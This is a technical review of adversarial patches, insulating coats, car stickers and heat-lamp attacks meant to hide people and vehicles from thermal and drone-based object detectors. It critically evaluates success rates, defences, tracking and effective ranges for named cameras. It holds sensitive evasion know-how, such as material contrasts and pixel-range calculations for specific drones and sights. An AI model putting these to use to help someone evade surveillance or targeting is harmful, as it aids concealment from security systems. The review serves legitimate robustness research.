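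Insulation would behave differently on a full-size car. Over a hot bonnet it would keep the outer surface much cooler than the surrounding paint, but on a door already close to air temperature it would have almost no effect. The trial supports only the conclusion that an insulating patch can defeat this detector on a small vehicle under the conditions of the video. The rerun on a 3D car model, which gave much weaker results, is a better guide to how the patch performs when seen from all sides.

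### Attacks computed on drone images

Two studies from 2026 attacked systems that combine a visible-light camera with an infrared one. Both used real drone images from DroneVehicle, a collection of 28,439 image pairs, but none of the vehicles in the images carried an adversarial pattern when photographed. According to *EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the DroneVehicle images were taken from heights of 80, 100 and 120 metres.

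*MEC-Patch* simulates a round or oval patch divided like a dartboard, with a different industrial material in each section. An evolutionary search chooses the materials, shape and position. In simulated tests on DroneVehicle, the patch hid 64.1% to 81.7% of vehicles from five detectors, while random patches hid 1.9% to 11.2%. In artificial scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, the patch hid 53.5% to 59.0%, while random patches hid at most 1.4%.

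The patch could cover up to 30% of the box around the vehicle. For a car 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, seen from directly above, that is about 2.5 square metres, or most of the roof and part of the bonnet. A patch a third of that size did not work well.

Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attack the way a detector combines the two images. Such a detector expects to find a vehicle in the same place in both. Their method, CamoShift, adds a patch that resembles rust, mud or camouflage paint, and also moves the vehicle a few pixels sideways in the infrared image. The shift in each direction is

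offset = 1.5 × s × tanh(g)

where s is the spacing of the detector's grid, which is 8, 16 or 32 pixels depending on the size of the vehicle, and g is a number that a small network computes for that vehicle. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the offset can't exceed 12 pixels at the finest spacing. If g is 0.5, the offset is 5.5 pixels.

The program erases the vehicle from the infrared image, fills the hole with invented background and pastes the vehicle back beside its original position, which no sticker or paint can do. Zhu, Ming and colleagues say that the shift represents the mismatch that arises when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. Such mismatches do occur, but the cameras cause them. If a moving car is 46 pixels long, a 12-pixel shift corresponds to about 1.2 metres, which the car covers in 86 milliseconds at 50 km/h. The cameras would have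 to be out of step by that much, in the right direction, and a parked car would not shift at all.

The team also reported results without this part of the attack. Against COMO, a detector designed to correct for misaligned cameras, the full method succeeded 64.2% of the time on DroneVehicle. The camouflaged patch without the shift succeeded 44.2% of the time, and a more conspicuous patch succeeded 53.1% of the time. An attacker using a real car could expect these lower rates at best.

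Even they depend on a program trained on paired images to predict how each printed colour will look in infrared. The prediction has some basis when the sun is shining, but it would fail at night, when a thermal camera is most useful.

CamoShift also shows how much ASR can depend on the definition of a miss. Against YOLOv8, the usual ASR was 93.7%, but it fell to 78.4% when the team also counted boxes at the vehicle's shifted position as detections. In roughly 15% of cases, then, the detector had found the vehicle but placed it a few pixels from the position used in the usual measure, and an operator searching for vehicles would not regard those cases as misses.

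### What a real aerial test involves

Researchers have tested printed patterns against ordinary cameras from above, and one of these trials gives an idea of the work a thermal version would take. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres.

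The team first photographed each site without any patterns, collecting 780 images of a street and 500 of a car park for designing the patches. They then computed separate roof patches for each site, with full access to the detector. For the street, they also made long strips to lie on the ground around a car. The flights needed approval from the aviation authority and staff to run them, and the cost prevented the team from testing every combination of sun, shade and movement. The car-park videos contain 1,084 frames with patches and 1,042 without, or about 43 and 42 seconds of film.

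The team measured the average object score with the patch as a fraction of the score without it.

| Car and lighting, roof patch, car parked | Street, 40 m | Car park, 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, sun | 0.251 | 0.509 |
| White, sun | 0.285 | 0.746 |
| White, shade | 0.197 | – |
| Blue, shade | – | 0.208 |

If a white car normally scores 0.9, the patch lowers its score to about 0.26 in the street but only 0.67 in the car park, where a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still find it. The extra height may be one cause, but the camera, the background and the patch also differed. The patch's effect varies just as much between cars, which a trial with a single vehicle would not have shown.

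Du and colleagues simulated random patches in the car park but did not film them. In the simulation, random patches lowered object scores by an average of 51%. The computed patterns, when filmed there, lowered scores by 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white car, so computing the patterns may have added little on those two cars.

The simulation also ranked the two designs in the wrong order. The strips on the ground lowered simulated scores by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but on film the roof patch was much better for both cars that the team tested with strips. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same order in new simulations. They suggest that strips lose their effect when the car stops slightly out of line or the camera moves, while a roof patch stays with the car. Their physical results are the ones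 from 2021, not from a second flight trial.

Attacks also weaken with height in simulation. Sun and colleagues digitally added patches to drone photographs and found that their patch against Faster R-CNN lowered AP to 17% at 50 metres, 29% at 70 metres and 51% at 90 metres. The patch's width in the image fell from 50 pixels to 30 over that range.

None of the thermal vehicle studies discussed here includes a flight of this kind. A thermal trial would also have to run both by day and at night, and record the temperature of each panel, the state of the engine and the weather. The sky is especially important because it can change how a metal sticker looks more than the engine does.

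### A roof that reflects the sky

Viewed from street level, a metal sticker mostly reflects walls, ground and other cars, all of them close to air temperature. An overhead camera views the roof, which reflects the sky. Clear, dry air gives off little long-wave radiation, so a clear sky appears very cold.

The example of the car panel at 40°C can be repeated with a sky at −20°C in place of surroundings at 20°C. A perfect emitter at −20°C gives off 232.9 watts per square metre. With the same emissivities as before, the radiation leaving each square metre of the roof is

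- 0.8 × 545.3 + 0.2 × 232.9 = 483 watts for bare paint, which appears to be at about 31°C
- 0.1 × 545.3 + 0.9 × 232.9 = 264 watts for film, which appears to be at about −12°C

The contrast between the film and the paint is about 42 degrees, three times the 14 degrees in the street-level example. It is somewhat smaller in the mid-wave band. At 4 micrometres, with the same sky temperature, the film would appear to be about −3°C and the paint about 34°C.

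Whether this hides the car depends on the ground around it. The next table gives the same calculation for a road with an emissivity of 0.95. The road is at 25°C by day and 5°C at night, and the low cloud is at 10°C.

| Conditions | Bare roof appears | Film appears | Road appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear sky, roof at 40°C | 31°C | −12°C | 23°C |
| Day, low cloud, roof at 40°C | 35°C | 13°C | 24°C |
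| Night, clear sky, roof at 5°C | 1°C | −17°C | 4°C |

On a clear day, the bare roof is about 7 degrees warmer than the road, while the film is 35 degrees colder than the road. Film that blends into the background at street level is therefore the most conspicuous object in the scene from above. Under low cloud, the colder film and the warmer bare roof stand out from the road about equally. A pattern designed for one kind of sky would have a different contrast under another.

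The simulations of overhead views don't account for how much colder a film can look on a roof than on a door. Zhu and colleagues gave their stickers a uniform grey level that matched their measurements of the film, so a sticker looked the same in both places. *MEC-Patch* leaves out reflected radiation, which would make the film look too cold. The paper argues that emission dominates when a vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. That is true of paint, which emits 436 of its 483 watts in the example, but the film emits only 55 of its 264 watts and reflects the rest. Without the reflected part, the film would appear to be at about −97°C.

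A cold patch could still defeat a detector. Detectors respond to learned shapes as well as to contrast, and one trained on warm cars might not recognise a car whose roof is broken up by black shapes. Chen and colleagues' foil patch worked in open country, which provides some support, but it was tested on people filmed from the ground. The training images for a drone-based detector would include many roofs under cold skies.

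Contrast adjustment might help conceal the rest of the vehicle. If the scene otherwise runs from 10°C to 40°C, a simple linear stretch puts the bare roof about 63 grey levels above the road. Film at −12°C widens the range to 52 degrees and shrinks the gap to about 36 levels. This makes the warm parts of the car fainter, but the film that causes the effect appears as a black shape on top of the car.

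A person looking at the screen would probably notice that shape, and so would a simple program that marks anything much colder or warmer than the ground. Natural surfaces rarely have such a cold patch with sharp edges. Greater distance would blur the pattern without removing it. If film covered half the roof and the camera could no longer separate film from paint, the roof would appear to be about 12°C on the clear day, still 11 degrees colder than the road. None of the vehicle trials included human observers or a program that searches for such temperature differences.

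Film on the roof is hardest to justify for a parked car on a clear night, when a thermal camera gives a drone the greatest advantage. The engine is cold, and film would raise the temperature difference between the roof and the road from about 3 degrees to 21.

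## Tests against unfamiliar detectors, defences and complete systems

Most of the success rates given so far are for the detector the researchers used to design the pattern. Someone hiding from a hostile drone has to rely on the pattern transferring to an unfamiliar detector, and has no way of knowing if it fails. The drone's operator can also install a new detector overnight, and the insulation fixed in a coat can't change in response.

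A pattern can lose most of its effect on an unfamiliar detector. In simulation, the aerogel coat that Zhu and colleagues designed against YOLOv9 hid 86.38% of people from that detector, but only 26.27% from a transformer detector called DINO.

### Designing on several detectors at once

The usual remedy is to lower the scores of several detectors together. For a second version of the coat, the team's program minimised

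L = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + λD

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the object scores that YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR give the person, and λD is a penalty for squares that crowd together.

Suppose pattern A scores 0.05 against YOLOv9 and 0.80 and 0.90 against the other two detectors, while pattern B scores 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. A is much better against YOLOv9, but the program selects B because its total is lower, at 1.00 compared with 1.75. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a pattern like A exploits a peculiarity of one network, while B has to disturb something that all three networks rely on and an unfamiliar detector may too.

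Minimising the sum of the scores does not guarantee this. A pattern with scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90 has a total of 0.95, which is lower than B's, although one of the three detectors would almost certainly find the person. Minimising the highest of the three scores would prevent that.

### Transfer results from 2021 to 2026

Designing an attack on several detectors dates back to the bulb board. Zhu, Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that a board designed this way also worked on detectors outside the set. However, in later simulations by other groups, the bulb pattern lowered the AP of YOLOv5 by only about 15 points.

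For the 2022 aerogel shirt, Zhu and colleagues also added up the scores of several detectors, but the shirt remained weak against a transformer. Chen and colleagues later tested its chequered pattern on YOLOv5 in simulation. The pattern hid 15.78% of people and lowered AP by about 9 points, whereas Zhu and colleagues had measured a drop of 87.7 points on YOLOv3. The patches were similar in size in both tests, so size can't explain the gap, but the two groups may have calculated AP differently.

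The car stickers transferred much better. Zhu, Liu and colleagues designed them on Faster R-CNN alone, yet in simulation the stickers hid the car from six other detectors 73% to 96% of the time. One possible reason is that the team used the same 3D car throughout, so only the detector changed. The 91.49% success rate on real cars is for Faster R-CNN, so it does not measure transfer.

Chen and colleagues designed their AdvDyn patch on YOLOv5, where it hid 81.18% of people in simulation. Its success against the other detectors varied widely:

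- RetinaNet: 85.83%
- SSD: 82.02%
- a variant of YOLOv3: 78.59%
- Faster R-CNN: 59.57%
- DETR: 49.54%
- YOLOv8: 23.95%

The paper gives an average of 65.81%, but this includes YOLOv5 itself. Without it, the average is 63.25%.

The result for YOLOv8 is surprising because it is a direct successor of YOLOv5, and it suggests that a shared name is a poor predictor of whether a pattern will transfer. A likely explanation is that YOLOv8 has no anchors, which are preset boxes that a detector adjusts to fit each object. DETR has none either, whereas YOLOv5 and the three detectors at the top of the list are one-stage designs with anchors.

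The 2026 coat provides the best evidence because Zhu and colleagues made both versions and tested them on people. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against six detectors that they did not use to design either version.

| Detector | Simulation, designed on YOLOv9 | Simulation, designed on three | Real coat, designed on YOLOv9 | Real coat, designed on three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 26.27% | 70.49% | 18.55% | 57.29% |
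| Mask R-CNN | 43.36% | 72.57% | 39.22% | 68.04% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.06% | 70.35% | 31.06% | 59.73% |
| YOLOv7 | 53.96% | 78.13% | 46.29% | 65.16% |
| YOLOv8 | 58.36% | 80.28% | 50.11% | 68.33% |
| YOLOv11 | 50.28% | 76.01% | 41.91% | 62.55% |

Designing on three detectors instead of YOLOv9 alone raised the real coat's average ASR from about 38% to 64%. Both coats have the same number of aerogel squares, so the improvement must come from how the squares are arranged. DINO still detected the wearer of the better coat in 43% of images.

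The paper gives no figures for ordinary coats or random squares against these detectors, and no image counts. Random squares had hidden 23% to 27% of people from YOLOv9, so the 18.55% against DINO may be no better than placing squares at random. Zhu and colleagues also do not report how well the coat designed on three detectors works against YOLOv9, so it is unclear how much success against a known detector an attacker gives up for better transfer.

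### How unfamiliar the detectors were

All of the "unseen" detectors in the coat trial are related to the three used to design the coat. Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN extend Faster R-CNN, DINO builds on Deformable DETR, and the rest are other versions of YOLO.

The size of the gains suggests that this matters. In simulation, the average ASR against four transformer detectors rose by 46 points once the design included a transformer. It rose by 30 points for the two relatives of Faster R-CNN and by 24 points for the three versions of YOLO, a family the first coat's design already included. The gain for YOLO shows that adding unrelated detectors also helps, but ASR rose most for the families new to the design. A stricter test would leave a whole family out of the design, for example designing on YOLO and Faster R-CNN and testing only on transformers.

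Another problem is that most studies in this field tune their detectors on the FLIR street images, and detectors trained on the same images probably share some weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues tuned YOLOv9 on FLIR but do not state which thermal images they used for the nine unseen detectors. They also tuned YOLOv9 on KAIST, another collection of street images, and their attack on this version reached an ASR of 83.27% in simulation. However, they may have computed a new pattern for it. If so, the result shows that the method works on other data, but does not show that a coat already made would work against the new version.

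A military detector could differ from the one an attack was designed against in its network, training images, viewpoint, camera and the way it converts temperatures to grey levels, all at once. Most published tests change only the network. In the fairest trial, one group would make a coat and another would test it on a detector that the first group had never seen and that was trained on images from a different camera.

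### Defences tested on the coat

Zhu and colleagues tried nine defences against the coat designed on YOLOv9, all in simulation.

| Defence | What it does | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.38% |
| Adversarial training | Adds people in patterned coats to the training images | 75.10% |
| DIFFender | Finds suspicious areas and repaints them with an image generator | 76.11% |
| PAD | Finds and removes patches | 76.80% |
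| Random squares | Adds people with random black squares to the training images | 77.20% |
| SAC | Finds patches with a separate network and blanks them out | 77.71% |
| Pixel mask | Blanks out one small square at a random place | 79.07% |
| Total variation minimisation | Rebuilds the image with fewer abrupt changes | 80.19% |
| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 81.86% |
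| Bit squeezing | Reduces 256 grey levels to 64 | 82.53% |

Simple filters do little because they are meant to remove faint, fine-grained changes. Reducing an image to 64 levels merges shades that differ by up to three levels, but an aerogel square can differ from the surrounding fabric by dozens. A median filter removes specks but keeps most of any square larger than its window. The patch-removal tools did slightly better but still struggled, probably because they were designed to remove a single, busy patch, while the coat has 36 plain squares spread over the body.

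Adversarial training worked best, with a patterned coat in one of every ten training images. When the team raised the share to two or three in ten, the detector's AP on ordinary images fell by more than 10%. The detector would then catch a few more people in patterned coats, but miss more people in ordinary clothes or raise more false alarms. Training with random black squares gave almost the same protection as training with the computed pattern (a difference of 2.1 points), so a defender doesn't need to know the exact pattern to get most of the benefit.

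These tests used a fixed attack pattern, which is realistic for an attacker without access to the defended detector. An attacker with access could compute a new pattern against that detector, and the defences might then be even less effective.

### Training on the order of temperatures

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, tried to reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training by using the order of brightness among objects in thermal images. The grey levels of people, cars and lamps change with the weather, but their order often stays the same. If people are brighter than cars in 90 of 100 images and darker in 10, the stability of that relation is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8.

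During training, the program first alters each image to do as much harm as possible, changing every pixel by up to 8 of 255 grey levels. It then compares the order of brightness inside the correct boxes with the order inside the boxes that the detector draws, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of classes and dₖ is the difference between the two ranks of class k. Suppose the correct order from dark to bright is background, car, person, lamp, but the detector's badly placed boxes swap the car and the person. Two ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

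The image's weight in training is 1 − ln(1 + 0.5ρ). The weight is 0.59 for a perfect match, 0.66 in the example and 1.69 for a completely reversed order, so the detector learns most from the images where it gets the order wrong. A smaller adjustment gives slightly more weight to images whose relations are stable.

Zhao and colleagues combined this weighting with an existing form of adversarial training, called SALC. The next table gives the AP of YOLOv8 on the FLIR images, averaged over all classes.

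| Training | Ordinary images | Images with every pixel altered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.7% | 7.9% |
| SALC | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| SALC with thermal relations | 63.6% | 52.9% |

The new method still lowers the detector's score on ordinary images by 5.1 points, compared with 9.5 for SALC alone. Training takes about 4% longer than with SALC alone, and the finished detector takes no longer per image.

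The attack in these results spreads a change of eight grey levels over the whole picture, equivalent to about one degree in a scene that runs from 10°C to 40°C. No garment could do this, and a physical pattern instead changes a few areas by a lot. Zhao and colleagues also tested the aerogel patch of Wei and colleagues. The new defence raised AP to 35.61%, from 25.62% with SALC, but the patch still hid most people, with an ASR of 65.63% compared with 71.39% against SALC. The paper describes this as a test of physical attacks, but the team drew the patch on FLIR images and did not film anyone wearing it. Two of the patch's three designers, Wei and Huang, also worked on the defence.

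The method is inherently weak against strong physical patterns because it relies on the order of brightness, which small pixel changes rarely reverse but materials can. In the earlier example of a car under a clear sky, metal film takes the roof from warmer than the road to far colder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large hot objects and extreme air temperatures can also change this order. They found smaller gains on KAIST, where almost all the labelled objects are pedestrians, so a detector that detects only people would have less to learn from.

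Neither team tested its defences on recordings of a real pattern. Zhu and colleagues could easily have done so, because they already had 2,000 images of people wearing the coat.

### Heat lamps against obstacle avoidance

In *The Heat is On*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues attacked the camera's own processing instead of the detector. They used a ceramic heat lamp, sold for reptile tanks, to disturb three thermal cameras of the kind used on cars and drones. The lamp could make real pedestrians disappear without their wearing anything special, and could also create false ones.

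The lamp hides pedestrians through the camera's contrast adjustment. Many cameras use plateau equalisation, which limits how much of the grey scale the most common temperatures can occupy. If no temperature is common enough to reach the limit, the camera falls back on the simple linear stretch described earlier, which a single hot object can distort. Suppose grey levels rise evenly with temperature in a scene that runs from 10°C to 40°C. A person at 30°C would be 85 grey levels brighter than a wall behind them at 20°C. Adding a lamp at 240°C would reduce that difference to 11.

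In night tests without the lamp, the detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the lamp on, all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the cameras. The results were similar on a car driving at 40 km/h, with miss rates of 93% to 100% for those two cameras and 43% to 78% for the third.

The team had set one of the two most affected cameras to use the linear stretch. How often a camera uses it in normal operation depends on the scene and the settings. With a limit of 2,500 pixels, 19% of the FLIR images would trigger it, and so would 61% of the images in another collection. A detector that reads the camera's raw values could avoid the problem if its own scaling ignored extreme temperatures.

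Some of the false pedestrians came from the camera's calibration. Thermal cameras regularly correct each pixel for drift, and a hot object that stays in view becomes part of the correction. When the object leaves, a dark shape remains until the next correction, which can be minutes later. In tests on the car at 40 km/h, detectors mistook such shapes for pedestrians in at least 91.8% of images from one camera, 83.6% from another and 55.1% from the third.

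Reflections inside the lens also produced false pedestrians, on the opposite side of the image from the lamp. This attack worked well when the camera stood still, but when the camera was on a vehicle moving at 2.5 km/h, the success rates were 76%, 28% and 24% for the three detectors. The lamp had to be within a metre or two of the camera.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their countermeasures on real recordings. One countermeasure ignores sharp spikes in the temperature distribution when it adjusts the contrast. With this change, Faster R-CNN found a pedestrian next to a lamp in 96.3% of images at 20 metres and in all images at 5 and 10 metres. Another stops correcting any pixel whose correction has risen for too many frames in a row. A third removes reflections by darkening the area opposite any very hot object. This could also darken a real pedestrian standing there, and the paper reports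 no test of this case.

None of these countermeasures would help against a patterned coat, which contains nothing unusually hot and leaves the camera's processing alone.

The study warns of emergency braking and collisions, but it tested only the detectors' output. The team drove the vehicles to collect images and counted the pedestrians the detectors missed or falsely reported. It did not connect the detectors to a tracker, a route planner or brakes, so the effect on a complete system is unknown.

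### What a second sensor changes

A second sensor helps most if it has its own detector and either detector can trigger the alarm. In the visible-thermal clothing trial, a visible-light detector missed 9.4% of people in ordinary clothes. If a thermal pattern hides someone in 80% of images and the two detectors' misses are independent, both miss the person in only about 7.5% of images. In darkness, when an operator most needs the thermal camera, the visible-light camera captures almost nothing, and the share missed by both rises to nearly 80%.

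A detector that merges thermal and visible images can be less reliable than two separate detectors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues simulated the lamp's effect on the thermal half of paired images and left the visible half unchanged. Pedestrian AP fell by 80 points for one combined detector and by 31 for another, from starting values of at least 94%. Reflections created false pedestrians in 91.1% and 98.0% of images, although the visible images showed nobody. The team suggests that such detectors learn to rely on the thermal image because it is usually better in poor light. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, however, a thermal pattern on clothing lowered a combined detector's AP by only about 14 points.

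Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, work in the dark, and thermal patterns do not affect them. Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that fog and rain weaken lidar and that radar is too coarse to show fine detail.

### What tracking over time changes

Most systems that monitor a moving scene use a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. A simple tracker might report a target once the detector has found it in at least three of five successive frames. If we assume that frames are independent, we can calculate how this rule affects the coat's performance from the simulated results with and without adversarial training.

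| | Found in one frame | Reported within five frames | Reported within ten groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (ASR 86.38%) | 13.6% | 2.0% | 19% |
| Adversarial training (ASR 75.10%) | 24.9% | 10.2% | 66% |

The rule helps the wearer at first because it discards isolated detections, but the chance of a report grows over 50 frames, which is a few seconds of video. The defence lowers the ASR by only 11 points, but it raises the chance of a report within 50 frames from about one in five to two in three, so it looks far more useful by this second measure.

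Real frames are not independent, and this can reverse the conclusion. At the other extreme, the detector would produce the same result for a person in every frame, so the tracker would report 13.6% or 24.9% of people however long it ran. Actual performance lies between these extremes and depends on how much the person and the camera move. The length of each unbroken run of misses would help to estimate it, but none of the trials described here includes that measurement.

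A tracker can also hold a target through short gaps in detection by predicting where it will be next. If the detector finds someone while their crossed arms cover the pattern, the tracker may keep following them for a while after they lower their arms. But trackers have weaknesses too, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite three earlier studies of direct attacks on them.

Requiring detections in three of five frames also filters out brief false targets, but not persistent ones. A lens reflection that causes a false detection in 24% of frames would pass this test only about 9% of the time, while a calibration mark that causes one in 91.8% of frames would almost always pass. A tracker that also checks motion could still reject the mark, because it stays in the same place in the image while the rest of the scene moves.

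## Calculations of range, from trial distances to targeting distances

Most of the success rates given so far come from tests within 15 metres, and many from tests within 8. A drone or a thermal sight (a weapon-mounted or handheld imager) may be 100 metres away or more. As distance increases, the squares on a coat become too small in the image to affect the detector, well before the person becomes too small to detect.

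### Success at measured distances

Zhu and colleagues found that the 2022 aerogel shirt's attack success rate (ASR) was above 80% from 3 to 7 metres and fell faster beyond that. They found that the 2026 coat's ASR stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and then fell quickly. In both tests, the volunteers faced the camera at eight distances up to 10 metres, with 100 images at each.

The HOTCOLD pastes lost most of their effect at 3 metres, and AdvDisplay fell to about 42% at 5 metres. AdvDyn's foil patch did better, with an ASR of 98.2% at 2 metres and 90.1% at 8 metres, but Chen and colleagues give only sample images beyond 15 metres. They also report 95.59% in a simulation on their own images, some of which show people more than 10 metres away, but they do not break this result down by distance. The bulb board's videos cover 3 to 15 metres, and their results are not broken down by distance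 either. The distance test for the car stickers was a simulation at 1 to 8 metres.

One trial showed the opposite trend. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the foil-faced patch made by Yong and colleagues worked best at 35 to 45 metres. But at a threshold of 0.1, the detector still found the person holding the patch in most images at that distance. Their confidence scores were merely low, which might have been due to distance alone.

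### Pixels on target

Distances in metres are misleading because a narrow lens magnifies the scene. The more useful quantity is the number of pixels that an object spans:

pixels = size ÷ (distance × angle per pixel)

Size and distance are in metres and the angle is in radians. The angle per pixel is the width of one pixel on the chip divided by the focal length of the lens. The FLIR street images came from a Tau 2 camera with a 13 mm lens. NERC, the British environmental research council, lists a drone camera with the same type of sensor, the same focal length and a pixel width of 17 micrometres. Each pixel therefore covers an angle of 17 ÷ 13, or about 1.31 milliradians (thousandths of a radian), which is about 1.3 cm at 10 metres and 13 cm at 100 metres.

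Each square on the 2026 coat is 6 cm wide. At 8 metres it spans 0.06 ÷ (8 × 0.00131), or 5.7 pixels, and at 100 metres less than half a pixel. A person 1.75 metres tall spans 167 pixels at 8 metres and 13 at 100. The bulb study by Zhu and colleagues, like several later simulations, used only people taller than 120 pixels, which for this camera means people within about 11 metres.

Small drones carry similar cameras. The Mavic 3T's thermal camera has 640 by 512 pixels, each 12 micrometres wide, and a 61° diagonal view, according to DJI's *Mavic 3 Enterprise* page. DJI's *Matrice 30 Series User Manual* (2022) lists a focal length of 9.1 mm for a thermal camera with the same view and pixel width, so each pixel covers 1.32 milliradians. The newer Matrice 4T's thermal camera has a focal length about a third longer, according to DJI's *Top Features of the Matrice 4 Series*, so each pixel covers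 about 1.0 milliradian.

A thermal sight usually has a narrower view. With 12-micrometre pixels and a 50 mm lens, for example, each pixel would cover 0.24 milliradians. The last row of the table describes a laboratory camera, not a sight, but FLIR sells it with a 7° lens that shows the effect of high magnification.

| Camera and lens | Milliradians per pixel | 6 cm square at 8 m | 6 cm square at 100 m | Person is 120 pixels tall at |
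|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR T560, 80° | 2.6 | 2.9 pixels | 0.2 pixels | 6 m |
| DJI Mavic 3T | 1.32 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 m |
| Street-image camera | 1.31 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 m |
| FLIR T630sc, 45° | 1.30 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 11 m |
| DJI Matrice 4T | 1.0 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 15 m |
| FLIR T630sc, 25° | 0.68 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 21 m |
| FLIR T560, 14° | 0.38 | 19.7 | 1.6 | 38 m |
| Example sight, 50 mm | 0.24 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 61 m |
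| FLIR A655sc, 7° | 0.19 | 39.5 | 3.2 | 77 m |

Zhu and colleagues filmed the shirt and the coat with a T630sc, but neither paper names the lens. At 3 metres, the 25° lens covers a height of only about 1 metre, while the 45° lens covers about 1.8 metres, just enough for a standing adult. If the team wanted whole bodies in the picture, it probably used the 45° lens. In that case, the coat began to fail when its squares spanned about 6 pixels. With the 25° lens, the squares would have spanned about 11 pixels at that point.

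A narrow lens magnifies the pattern as well as the target, so it increases the distance at which the pattern can work. A square that spans 6 pixels at 8 metres through the 45° lens would span 6 pixels at about 53 metres through the 7° lens. A coat that stops working at 8 metres in a trial might therefore still work at 50 metres against a high-magnification sight with a detector.

### Where the detector works and the pattern does not

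Detectors can find people well below 120 pixels. Of the 9,900 images in the FLIR collection that contain people, only 1,011 passed the bulb study's 120-pixel filter. YOLOv9 reached an average precision (AP) of 0.95 for people on the FLIR test images, which would be impossible if it missed most of the people below that size.

None of the trials measured the smallest image of a person that a detector can find, so the next table shows results for two assumed minimums, 40 pixels and 20 pixels. In both cases, the coat is assumed to need 6 pixels per square.

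| Camera | Coat begins to fail | Detector's limit, if 40 pixels | Detector's limit, if 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mavic 3T | 8 m | 33 m | 66 m |
| DJI Matrice 4T | 10 m | 44 m | 88 m |
| Example sight, 50 mm | 42 m | 182 m | 365 m |
| FLIR A655sc, 7° | 53 m | 230 m | 461 m |

With each camera, the detector's maximum range is four to nine times the distance at which the coat begins to fail. A camera's lens does not affect this ratio, because it magnifies the person and the squares equally. If the trial used the 25° lens, the ratio is nearly twice as large.

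This is a serious problem for anyone hiding from an approaching drone. On these assumptions, a Mavic 3T could first detect the wearer at 33 to 66 metres, where the pattern has little effect. The drone would have to come within about 8 metres for the coat to work as it did in the trial. At 100 metres, the wearer is only 13 pixels tall and the detector may miss them in any clothes.

Once the squares are smaller than a pixel, the camera records an average of insulated and bare fabric. The 12 squares on the front of the coat have a total area of 0.043 square metres. If the front measures 50 by 70 cm, they cover about 12% of it. In the earlier example with air at 20°C, the squares were 7 degrees cooler than the bare fabric, so the blurred torso would appear only about 0.9 degrees cooler than it would without them.

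For vehicles, the closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who digitally added patches to colour drone images. The table gives each detector's AP on vehicles without a patch and on vehicles with a patch computed against that detector.

| Detector | 50 m, ordinary / patched | 70 m, ordinary / patched | 90 m, ordinary / patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0% / 17.5% | 94.7% / 29.0% | 95.7% / 51.1% |
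| DETR | 95.2% / 50.7% | 93.1% / 73.9% | 91.5% / 87.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.2% / 33.7% | 98.9% / 10.0% | 99.1% / 74.5% |

At 90 metres, all three detectors still found ordinary vehicles almost as well as at 50, but the patches had lost much of their effect. The patch against DETR lowered AP by only 4 points. The patch against YOLOv8 worked best at 70 metres, so the effect did not always decline steadily with distance. These simulations used visible light, so the distances don't apply to thermal cameras, but they show the same kind of gap between the range at which a detector works and the range at which a patch does.

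### Larger and coarser patterns

To span 6 pixels at 100 metres on the Mavic 3T's camera, each square would have to be enlarged to a width of 79 cm, which is wider than a torso. Through the 7° lens, 11 cm would be enough.

Zhu and colleagues tested larger squares in simulation, keeping the number at 36 and the distance at 2.5 to 5 metres. The last column of the table below adds the distance at which a square of each size would span 6 pixels on the street-image camera.

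| Width of square | ASR at 2.5–5 m | Spans 6 pixels at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 51.30% | 3 m |
| 4 cm | 70.07% | 5 m |
| 6 cm | 86.38% | 8 m |
| 8 cm | 85.95% | 10 m |
| 10 cm | 81.31% | 13 m |
| 12 cm | 78.12% | 15 m |

Doubling the width from 6 to 12 cm loses about 8 points close up and might double the range. That would be worthwhile for someone who expects to be seen from 15 metres, but the range would still fall far short of 100 metres.

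Even the doubling is uncertain, because range may not grow in proportion to cell size. If the 2022 shirt's full pattern of 100 by 100 cells filled the 1.5-metre cloth on which the team printed it, each cell was 1.5 cm wide, a quarter of the width of the squares on the later coat. Yet the shirt worked up to 7 metres and the coat only up to 8. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because neighbouring cells on the shirt could merge into larger dark areas and the tests used different detectors.

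Coarser patterns also leave the designer fewer choices. Chen and colleagues got an ASR of 74.91% with a grid of eight by six cells and about 7 points less with six by four. For the shirt, a repeating unit of 10 by 10 cells lowered AP by 64.9%, compared with 87.7% for 20 by 20. AdvDyn also lost 18 points with a finer grid of 11 by 9 cells, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising so many cells.

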